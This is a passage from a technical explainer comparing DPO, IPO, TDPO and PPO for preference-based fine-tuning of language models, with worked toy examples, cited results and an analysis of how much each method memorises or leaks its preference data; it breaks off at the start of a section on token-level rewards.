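Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, and $u$ is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses' implicit rewards. DPO uses the same loss that trains PPO's reward model, but with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. The policy therefore has to fit the labels by changing its own probabilities for the stored responses.

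Writing the reward this way loses no generality in theory. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function is equivalent in this sense to one that can be written as a log-ratio for some policy.

### One update on a stored pair

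Each training step needs four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model. In the toy pair, the policy equals the reference model before training, so $u$ is zero and the loss is 0.693. After training with $\beta$ at 0.1, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.07 and the rejected one has -0.14, so $u$ is about 0.208 and the loss is about 0.595.

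That is a small drop for a large change in behaviour, since the policy has gone from favouring the rejected response to favouring the chosen one. But $\sigma(u)$ is still only 0.55, which means that the policy, read as a reward model, gives the annotator's choice a 55% chance. Raising that to 95% takes a margin of about 3, which at this $\beta$ means multiplying the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. An average shift of 0.15 in the log-probability of every token would be enough if each response had 100 tokens. Changes too small to notice at any single token can add up to a large total, which could help someone trying to detect the pair.

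The gradient of the loss shows what the policy learns from each pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The term for the chosen response is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, and the term for the rejected response has the opposite sign. Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the update acts on every token of both stored responses. In a real run, this would include A and B, whose probabilities the toy example holds fixed.

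The factor $\sigma(-u)$ scales the gradient for each pair. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong, and it shrinks as the margin grows, as in reward-model training. At the end of the toy example it is still 0.448. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without this factor, the model could degenerate.

Pairs that go against the general pattern should keep a large weight the longest, because learning from the other pairs doesn't help with them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models had to memorise such pairs, including those where the user chose a one-word answer or a refusal. In DPO, the larger updates from these pairs directly change the policy's probabilities for the exact wording of the responses. DPO should therefore memorise unusual pairs most, although this is a prediction from the gradient.

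A common step before DPO exposes the model to the chosen responses even more. Rafailov and colleagues prefer to start from the fine-tuned model that wrote the responses. When that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. The final policy has then trained on the same wording in two stages. The reference model has also learned that wording, so comparing the two models would miss whatever was memorised in the first stage.

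### Where the equivalence with PPO breaks down

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the same policy is optimal for both PPO's goal and DPO's population loss if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches its own optimum. The population loss is an average over all the comparisons that the source of the data could produce, but a real dataset has a limited number of pairs, usually with one or a few labels each.

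PPO's KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates during training, while DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on stored responses. In the toy pair, as d becomes less likely after B, other tokens become more likely. DPO's loss is 0.595 whether those tokens continue the sentence sensibly or produce gibberish. PPO would probably sample some of the new continuations, score them and penalise their drift from the reference model.

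Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy PPO can arrive at by optimising a fully trained reward model also minimises DPO's loss, but that the reverse is false. Their counterexample has three possible responses and a single preference pair:

| Policy | Response 1 (chosen) | Response 2 (rejected) | Response 3 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
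| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Here DPO's loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Any policy with $b = 0$ and $a > 0$ minimises this loss, including one that nearly always gives the third response, which nobody rated. PPO can't produce that policy because the reference model gives the third response zero probability.

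This example is an idealised extreme, because a real language model gives every response a nonzero probability. The theorem also describes which policies minimise the loss, but training that starts at the reference model and moves in small steps may never get near the worst of them. The problem still appeared in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved towards them.

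*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a further condition. The policy that best meets PPO's goal must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. When it doesn't, DPO's loss can fall while the policy being trained still favours the rejected response. Suppose training on the toy pair had raised the chosen response's probability only from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowered the rejected one's from 0.20 to 0.18. The loss would have dropped to 0.679, but the rejected response would still have been more likely.

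This condition fails easily. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A rejected response that is 15 tokens shorter can start with a bigger advantage than that if each token has a probability of about 0.5. But the failure is not always harmful. A long, careful answer is less likely than a short, poor one partly because it has more tokens, and a policy can give good answers most of the time even if no single answer is likely.

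### Labels that look certain, and IPO

Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first of two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct reward margin is then 1.39. But if the dataset has only one label per pair, this pair looks the same as one on which everyone would agree. Even with three independent labels, all three would favour the first response 51% of the time.

Given such labels, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin $u$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so training keeps widening the margin. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the probabilities must move to reach a given margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if one response always wins, the optimal policy gives the other a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty.

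This pressure plausibly encourages memorisation. When similar pairs have conflicting labels, no general rule can fit them all, but a large enough model can still widen the margin on each pair by learning details specific to it.

PPO's reward model has the same loss and in principle the same problem, since the ideal scores are infinitely far apart when one response is always preferred. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this does less damage in PPO because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can hold the policy near the reference model. DPO has no reward model to underfit. Stopping training early can limit the damage, as it does for reward models, but the DPO loss is still lowest when the gap between the two responses' implicit scores is infinite.

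Their proposed cure is IPO. The standard goal amounts to maximising the log-odds that a response beats its rivals, and log-odds grow without limit as the chance of winning approaches 1. IPO maximises the chance itself, which can't exceed 1, and so the KL penalty always carries some weight. For a dataset of recorded choices, this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad h = \frac{\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

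The quantity $h$ is DPO's margin before multiplication by $\beta$. In the toy pair it rises from 0 to 2.08. The target is 5, so the loss falls from 25 to about 8.5, and training would continue. If $h$ passed 5, the gradient would reverse and bring it back down. At the target, DPO's margin $u$ would be 0.5 for any $\beta$, which is a 62% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same reason for using IPO, which is that removing the learned reward leaves DPO under-regularised. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts IPO's bounded preferences with DPO's unbounded implicit reward, which can overwhelm the KL term.

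IPO limits the gap between the two responses, but not the probability of either one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the best policy is therefore almost never unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it is unique when the data cover every response the reference model could write. Ordinary datasets cover almost none of those responses, so the objection seems right in practice.

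A fixed margin may also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target margin, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks that response higher. IPO also still trains directly on the stored responses, and in Pappu and colleagues' experiments it leaked more of its training data than training through a reward model did. A bounded margin is therefore not enough to prevent memorisation.

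### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. In the toy pair, the chosen response doubled in probability and the rejected one fell to a quarter. If the chosen response's probability had instead halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and the rejected one's had fallen to a sixteenth, from 0.20 to 0.0125, the margin and the loss would be the same, even though both responses would have become less likely.

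This happens often in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the length of the responses. To rule these out, the researchers trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. The models had already had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

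The probability of the chosen answer still dropped by at least 0.21 in every setting, and by as much as 0.96. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. That was mostly harmless, since much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Results with IPO were similar.

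They trace the effect to how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. A language model stores a vector for each token and gives more probability to tokens whose vectors align with its current internal state. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes part of what made "No" likely, and the tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with the difference. These tokens may be unrelated to the chosen answer or even mean the opposite.

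For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity with what they call the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with a high score contribute most to the fall in the chosen response's probability. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

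Removing high-scoring pairs prevented this better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen responses. It should also protect privacy better, because the fine-tuning term would make the model more likely to reproduce those responses exactly.

Likelihood displacement can make a response harder to extract while leaving its preference pair detectable. When the policy becomes less likely to write a stored response, that response is harder to extract, at least by ordinary sampling. But the margin between the chosen and rejected responses has still grown, and an attacker who has the pair and can query both the policy and the reference model could compute it. A score based on that margin would be just as high as if the chosen response had gained probability, whereas a score based only on the chosen response's log-probability would be misleading. The margin reveals that the pair was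 used in training only if it has grown more than the margins of similar pairs the policy never trained on. Feng and colleagues found that DPO's preference data is easier to detect than PPO's, but we can infer little from this about how much of the text a DPO policy would reproduce.

### How implicit and explicit rewards generalise

A DPO policy also works as a reward model, since its implicit reward can rank any two responses. If it ranks training pairs well and new pairs badly, it has probably learned something specific to the training text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models of the kind PPO uses, training both from the same language models with the same preference data and loss. The only difference was that the implicit reward came from the model's log-probabilities and the explicit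 reward came from a separate output layer.

In the simplest test, the chosen responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The researchers wrote four of each, trained the models on them, and tested the models on paraphrases. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were correct about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit models tend to rank the paraphrases the wrong way round.

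An explicit reward model computes its score from a single internal vector that represents the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so raising the score of one tends to raise the scores of the others. DPO's implicit reward depends instead on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one token more likely at a given position takes probability away from others. If "Certainly" becomes more likely as the first word of an answer, "Absolutely" may become less likely, even though it would do just as well.

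Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for one-token responses and a model whose internal vectors stay fixed during training. In this setting, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens it hasn't trained on, while an explicit one can generalise if the vectors are well organised.

The difference was smaller with ordinary data. The table gives average accuracy over six language models of one to eight billion parameters:

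| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different maths benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
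| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards generalised worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and better when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the better result open.

The first row is probably the most informative about memorisation. If both kinds of model fit their training pairs equally well, the gap between training and test accuracy is about ten points larger for the implicit one. That gap is close to what counterfactual memorisation measures, if success means ranking a pair correctly. But the study didn't test the same pair with and without training on it, and a model can rely on particular words without remembering whole responses. The result supports the expectation that DPO retains more of the wording, but doesn't establish it.

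Another of their experiments shows that a model can rank responses accurately without being able to produce the correct ones. Each prompt described a network of points, and the task was to recognise a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models ranked correct routes above incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on unseen networks, slightly better than the explicit models. But they could not generate any correct routes, even for the networks in their training data.

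The formula for the implicit reward explains how this is possible. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward of 1 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce the response. A 100-token response with a starting probability of $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ would end at about $1.7 \times 10^{-26}$. An attacker with access to both models could easily see the increase, but sampling from the policy would practically never produce the response.

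Some developers combine the two approaches in iterative DPO. They fit an explicit preference model to the stored pairs, have the policy generate new responses, label these with the preference model, and run DPO on the labelled responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that this consistently beats DPO on the stored pairs alone, and that the explicit model classifies generated responses more accurately than the implicit one. When iterative DPO trains only on the new responses, the stored responses stay out of the policy's loss, as they do in PPO.

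### Comparing the trained models

If DPO leaks more than PPO, a developer will want to know how switching to PPO would affect quality. In a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, by margins ranging from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 points on both UltraFeedback and conversations from Chatbot Arena. The choice of data made a much larger difference, with the average scores of DPO models ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

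Some of the differences between PPO and DPO come largely from a single dataset. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety is due to Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 against DPO's 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two were within a point of each other. More than half of PPO's deficit in truthfulness comes from one synthetic dataset, Nectar. PPO's lead in coding is more consistent, since it was ahead on four datasets and almost level on the fifth.

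Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. On a set of competitive programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% and the DPO model none, although the model they both started from solved 15.2%. The programming comparison was unequal because PPO trained on the results of running the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO trained on a stored collection of correct and incorrect programs.

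PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. With normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model, the success rate reached 44.4%.

In their safety experiments, DPO did worse when the starting model was poorly matched to the preference data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%, but it also increases the privacy risk because it adds a stage of next-token training on the same text. Filtering out pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised the rate to 95.8%, and iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but both methods left the model much less helpful than PPO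 did.

More recent results are less one-sided. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compares DPO on HH-RLHF with reinforcement learning through a reward model, using GRPO in place of PPO. As the DPO policy moved away from the reference model, it became steadily better at ranking unseen pairs, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range tested. But while both policies were close to the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. A developer who stops DPO early may therefore lose little quality, and might also reduce memorisation.

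In June 2026, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked at what six training methods change inside a model. They used three models of three to four billion parameters and versions of UltraFeedback suited to each method. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored by another language model, neither DPO nor PPO was clearly better:

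| Model | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 |

DPO and PPO differed more clearly in how they changed the model's internals. Sinha and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell chosen from rejected responses using the model's activations. The probes did worse after DPO on Llama and Qwen, but about the same after PPO. They then compared each model before and after training using crosscoders, networks that learn a common set of features for two models. DPO kept most of the original features but rotated many of them, while PPO largely preserved their geometry.

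The study did not measure memorisation, so its results don't establish a link between PPO's smaller effect on the model's geometry and its lower leakage. A method that simply changed the model less would also preserve its geometry, however it used the preference data. The researchers used only small models and trained them with LoRA, which itself tends to reduce memorisation. They describe their analysis as diagnostic, since they did not intervene on the features to test whether the rotation affects the model's behaviour.

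## TDPO: a limit on drift at each token

When DPO makes a rejected token less likely, its loss doesn't depend on which other tokens become more likely instead. TDPO adds a term that depends on the policy's whole next-token distribution at every position of a stored response. Zeng, Liu and colleagues proposed TDPO in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) after observing that a DPO policy drifts from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. They suspected that this drift made the model's writing less varied.

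Despite its name, TDPO has no explicit token-level rewards to learn from, as *T-REG* (2024) points out. It uses the same preference pairs as DPO, in which a person labels whole responses, and it trains no reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists it beside methods that do score or weight individual tokens. Other papers use the same initials for different losses. For example, *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "TDPO" for a version of DPO that multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight based on the model's confidence and has no KL term.

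### From whole responses to token choices

The derivation treats writing as a series of decisions. At each step the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Suppose that the reference model finishes the response after a token $z$. The expected total reward is then $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t, z)$, and its average over the reference model's own choices of $z$ is $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)$. The advantage $A_{\mathrm{ref}} = Q_{\mathrm{ref}} - V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is how much better $z$ is than the reference model's average choice. TDPO's training goal is to pick tokens with a high advantage while staying close to the reference model:

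$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t, z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored dataset, so the policy chooses only the next token, after a beginning taken from a stored response. In PPO, the policy also writes the beginning. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise replaces the policy's own beginnings with stored ones, and describes this as a relaxation that makes the problem solvable. The substitution also makes the method depend on the stored text from the start.

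The best policy has the same form as in DPO, but for one token at a time:

$$\pi^*(z \mid s_t) = \frac{1}{Z(s_t)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s_t) \exp\Big(\frac{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t, z)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The partition function $Z$ now depends on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Two responses to the same prompt soon diverge, so their partition functions differ and don't cancel as they do in DPO.

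Zeng, Liu and colleagues get around this by rewriting the Bradley-Terry model with advantages. They assume that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. A token's advantage is then its reward plus the change in $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from before the token to after it. Adding these up along the response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, which is the same for both responses. The chance of a person preferring $y_w$ therefore depends only on the difference between the two sums of advantages:

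$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^w, y_{w,t}) - \sum_t A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^l, y_{l,t})\Big)$$

An advantage compares tokens that follow the same beginning, so $Z(s_t)$ cancels inside each advantage. Substituting the formula for the best policy gives

$$\sum_t A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\, D(y), \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

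The first term is DPO's implicit reward. The second, $D(y)$, is the sequential KL, which adds up the drift at every position of the response. In training, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ replaces $\pi^*$.

The divergence in $D(y)$ is the forward KL, which puts the reference model first, whereas the training goal puts the policy first. The forward KL is an average weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so it grows quickly when the policy gives very low probability to tokens that the reference model would often have written. This is why Zeng, Liu and colleagues expected it to preserve variety.

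TDPO has this extra term because it measures advantages against the reference model. A token-level derivation can also produce DPO's ordinary loss, without the term. *T-REG* gives one, from later work by Rafailov and others, in which each token's reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that TDPO still models preferences between whole responses, so it does not directly enforce a good choice at each token.

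### The two losses

Write $D_w$ and $D_l$ for the sequential KL on the chosen and rejected responses, and $u$ for DPO's margin. The first version of the method uses the derived formula as it stands:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}_1} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u - \beta(D_l - D_w)\big)\big]$$

The minus sign in front of $D_l$ discourages drift along the rejected response. But $D_w$ has a plus sign, so the policy can lower the loss by drifting further from the reference model along the chosen response. Zeng, Liu and colleagues explain that training then raises the stored token's log-ratio while lowering the average log-ratio of the alternatives, which speeds up training but increases drift.

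They preferred stability, so the second version changes how the term for the chosen response works:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}_2} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u - \alpha\beta(D_l - \mathrm{sg}(D_w))\big)\big]$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, keeps the current value of $D_w$ in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the update, so the correction no longer rewards more drift on the chosen response. The coefficient $\alpha$, normally 0.5, sets the strength of the correction.

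In the toy pair, only the second tokens change. If all other second tokens keep their relative proportions, the sequential KL is

$$D_w = 0.2 \log \tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.8 \log \tfrac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 0.092, \qquad D_l = 0.4 \log \tfrac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.6 \log \tfrac{0.6}{0.9} \approx 0.311$$

The loss is about 0.604 for TDPO1 and 0.600 for TDPO2, against 0.595 for DPO. Unlike DPO's loss, the TDPO losses depend on which tokens gained the probability that d lost. If all of it had gone to one nonsense token that the reference model almost never writes, $D_l$ would be about 0.555 and TDPO2's loss about 0.605.

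The updates show how differently the methods train more clearly than the losses, which are too close together. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Differentiating each loss with respect to the logits of c and d shows how strongly each method raises or lowers them in the trained toy policy. The figures leave out $\beta$ and the pair's overall weight, which is about 0.45 for all three methods.

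| Method | Loss | Push on c (chosen) | Push on d (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.595 | +0.60 | -0.90 |
| TDPO1 | 0.604 | +0.80 | -0.60 |
| TDPO2, α = 0.5 | 0.600 | +0.60 | -0.75 |

DPO's push on c is one minus the policy's probability for c, so it fades as the policy becomes certain of c. TDPO1's push on c is one minus the reference model's probability for c, which never changes, so it stays at 0.80 even when the policy writes c every time. The weight on the whole pair, which multiplies this push, does still shrink. The stop-gradient restores DPO's push on c and leaves a weaker push on d.

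TDPO2 slows the drift on rejected responses but doesn't cap it at the usual $\alpha$ of 0.5, where the loss keeps falling as the probability of d approaches zero. The loss sets a floor on a token's probability only when $\alpha$ times the reference model's probability for that token exceeds 1. For d, that requires an $\alpha$ above 2.5. With $\alpha$ at 5, the loss would push the probability of d back up once it fell below 0.25.

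The correction also requires more computation. DPO needs only the reference model's log-probability for each stored response, which a developer can compute once and save. TDPO needs the reference model's distribution over the entire vocabulary at every position.

### The original experiments

Zeng, Liu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Under DPO, sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. TDPO2 kept the two closer together. TDPO1 controlled drift less well because it increased drift on the chosen responses, as expected from its loss. Both versions earned more reward than DPO at a given distance from the reference model, and TDPO2 earned the most. Larger values of $\alpha$, from 1 to 5, controlled drift more tightly but made the reward harder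 to improve.

The drift curves are good evidence that the added term works as its designers intended. To test whether it also produces a better model, they used Anthropic's HH dataset and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They measured accuracy against the chosen responses in the test set, and variety by the predictive entropy of 25 sampled responses. They also tested f-DPO, an earlier variant that replaces DPO's KL constraint with a forward KL constraint.

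| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

Most of the gain in entropy seems to come from using a forward KL in some form, since f-DPO's entropy is nearly as high as TDPO1's. Only TDPO2 improves accuracy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the same models' answers on MT-Bench, and TDPO2 won more often than DPO, PPO or TDPO1.

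### Later comparisons

The advantage has not held up well on newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested TDPO as a baseline for their own token-level method and found it "very close" to DPO. The table gives win rates against versions of GPT-4, with DPO first and TDPO second. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, and PairRM and ArmoRM are the reward models that ranked the training responses.

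| Starting model and data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7, 40.7 | 30.4, 30.2 | 37.5, 39.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8, 41.3 | 36.2, 36.7 | 46.3, 42.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6, 30.3 | 23.2, 23.1 | 29.4, 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 40.8, 41.5 | 26.4, 27.0 | 43.1, 40.0 |
| Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning only, UltraFeedback | 9.9, 11.0 | 10.2, 11.7 | 19.5, 15.7 |

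A weak penalty could plausibly explain the similarity. Zhu and colleagues gave TDPO the same settings as DPO plus a "KL-penalty scale" of 0.01. If that number is $\alpha$, it is one-fiftieth of the value in the original experiments. In the toy pair, it would change the push on d only from -0.90 to -0.897, making TDPO2 practically the same as DPO.

That can't explain the results in *T-REG*, which searched for the best TDPO settings within the recommended range and still found that both versions scored below DPO. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35.9% with DPO, 29.1% with TDPO1 and 34.0% with TDPO2. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 58.6%, 46.7% and 55.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for response length, TDPO2 scored 3.8 points below DPO on Llama and 4.6 points below on Gemma.

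In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that TDPO averaged lower than DPO across six tests of general ability on Mistral 7B (58.41 against 59.30) but higher on Llama 3 8B (67.91 against 66.24). Much of the gap on Mistral came from school-level maths problems, where TDPO scored 28.65 and DPO 34.87. The researchers also measured variety on 100 prompts from UltraFeedback and put TDPO in the same group as DPO, with fairly low entropy and similar samples. This is hard to reconcile with the large difference in entropy on the HH dataset.

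These comparisons used different training data from the original experiments and newer, mostly larger models. Like *T-REG*, Zhu and colleagues also trained mostly on responses that the starting model had written itself, which may reduce the harmful drift that TDPO is meant to correct. TDPO2 could still help a small model trained on text from other sources, but developers have no strong reason to expect it to improve answers in general.

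### What the loss implies for memorisation

No published study appears to have measured how much preference data TDPO leaks, so any estimate must be inferred from how TDPO trains. Recent privacy work still uses DPO. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, for example, adds preference pairs about privacy to the training data but leaves DPO's loss unchanged.

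TDPO2 probably does not protect the chosen response from memorisation. It pushes on the chosen tokens just as DPO does, and it gives the pair a slightly larger weight than DPO whenever the rejected response has drifted more than the chosen one (0.451 against 0.448 in the toy case). TDPO1 pushes harder than DPO on chosen tokens that the policy has already learned, so the policy might well retain more of their wording.

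For the rejected response, the protection depends on how probable each token was under the reference model. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.9 and training has cut it to 0.5, TDPO2's push against that token is 40% weaker than DPO's. If the probability has gone from 0.01 to 0.001, the push is less than 1% weaker. Names, diagnoses and account numbers are usually improbable tokens, at least where they first appear, so the correction should restrain changes to ordinary phrasing but have very little effect on changes to the details that would identify someone.

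The preference label may also be no safer under TDPO2 than under DPO. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack that scores both responses with the aligned model and with a prior model that never saw the labels, then checks whether the aligned model makes the annotator's choice easier to guess. TDPO2 still widens the margin between the two responses' log-ratios, which such an attack can use. When the rejected response has drifted more than the chosen one, TDPO2 needs a wider margin than DPO to reach the same loss. But it may approach that margin more slowly, so after a fixed number of steps its margin could be wider or narrower than DPO's.

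TDPO's effect on extraction is also uncertain. If TDPO does make a policy's writing more varied, random sampling should reproduce any particular stored response less often. But Pappu and colleagues extracted text by taking the most probable token at each step, and more varied writing need not change which token is most probable. TDPO could also make extraction easier. DPO often makes chosen responses less likely as a side effect of making similar rejected ones less likely. Reducing the probability of rejected responses less strongly could leave the chosen ones more probable, and so easier to extract.

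The best argument for lower leakage is that TDPO2 may change the policy less. Other things being equal, a model that stays nearer its starting point on the stored responses reveals less about them. A larger $\alpha$ would strengthen this effect for predictable tokens in rejected responses, though the IMDb results suggest that it would also make training less effective. Staying near the reference model can't remove anything that model had already memorised, and in the HH experiment Zeng, Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the chosen responses.

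TDPO could leak less than DPO, but its loss doesn't guarantee this. Testing it would take fairly little work, since existing attacks on DPO models also work on TDPO models without changes. A researcher could train both from the same reference model on the same pairs, compare their leakage at equal accuracy on unseen pairs, and vary $\alpha$ to see whether the added term makes any difference.

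## Token-level rewards in PPO and DPO

A 300-token answer may get a low score because of one wrong date, but the score doesn't show which tokens were responsible. Working this out is called credit assignment. In PPO, the reward model's score arrives with the last token, and the value network learns from many sampled responses which earlier tokens tend to lead to high scores. DPO puts the same weight on every token of a response in the preference data, including tokens that had nothing to do with the rater's choice. TDPO limits how far the model drifts from the reference model at each token, but it doesn't estimate which tokens deserve credit.

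Token-level reward methods score each token separately. PPO can use these scores as rewards for text the policy has just written, and variants of DPO can use them to weight the tokens of stored responses. Of the two, only the DPO variants include the stored responses in the policy's loss, so the choice between them affects memorisation.

### Where token scores come from

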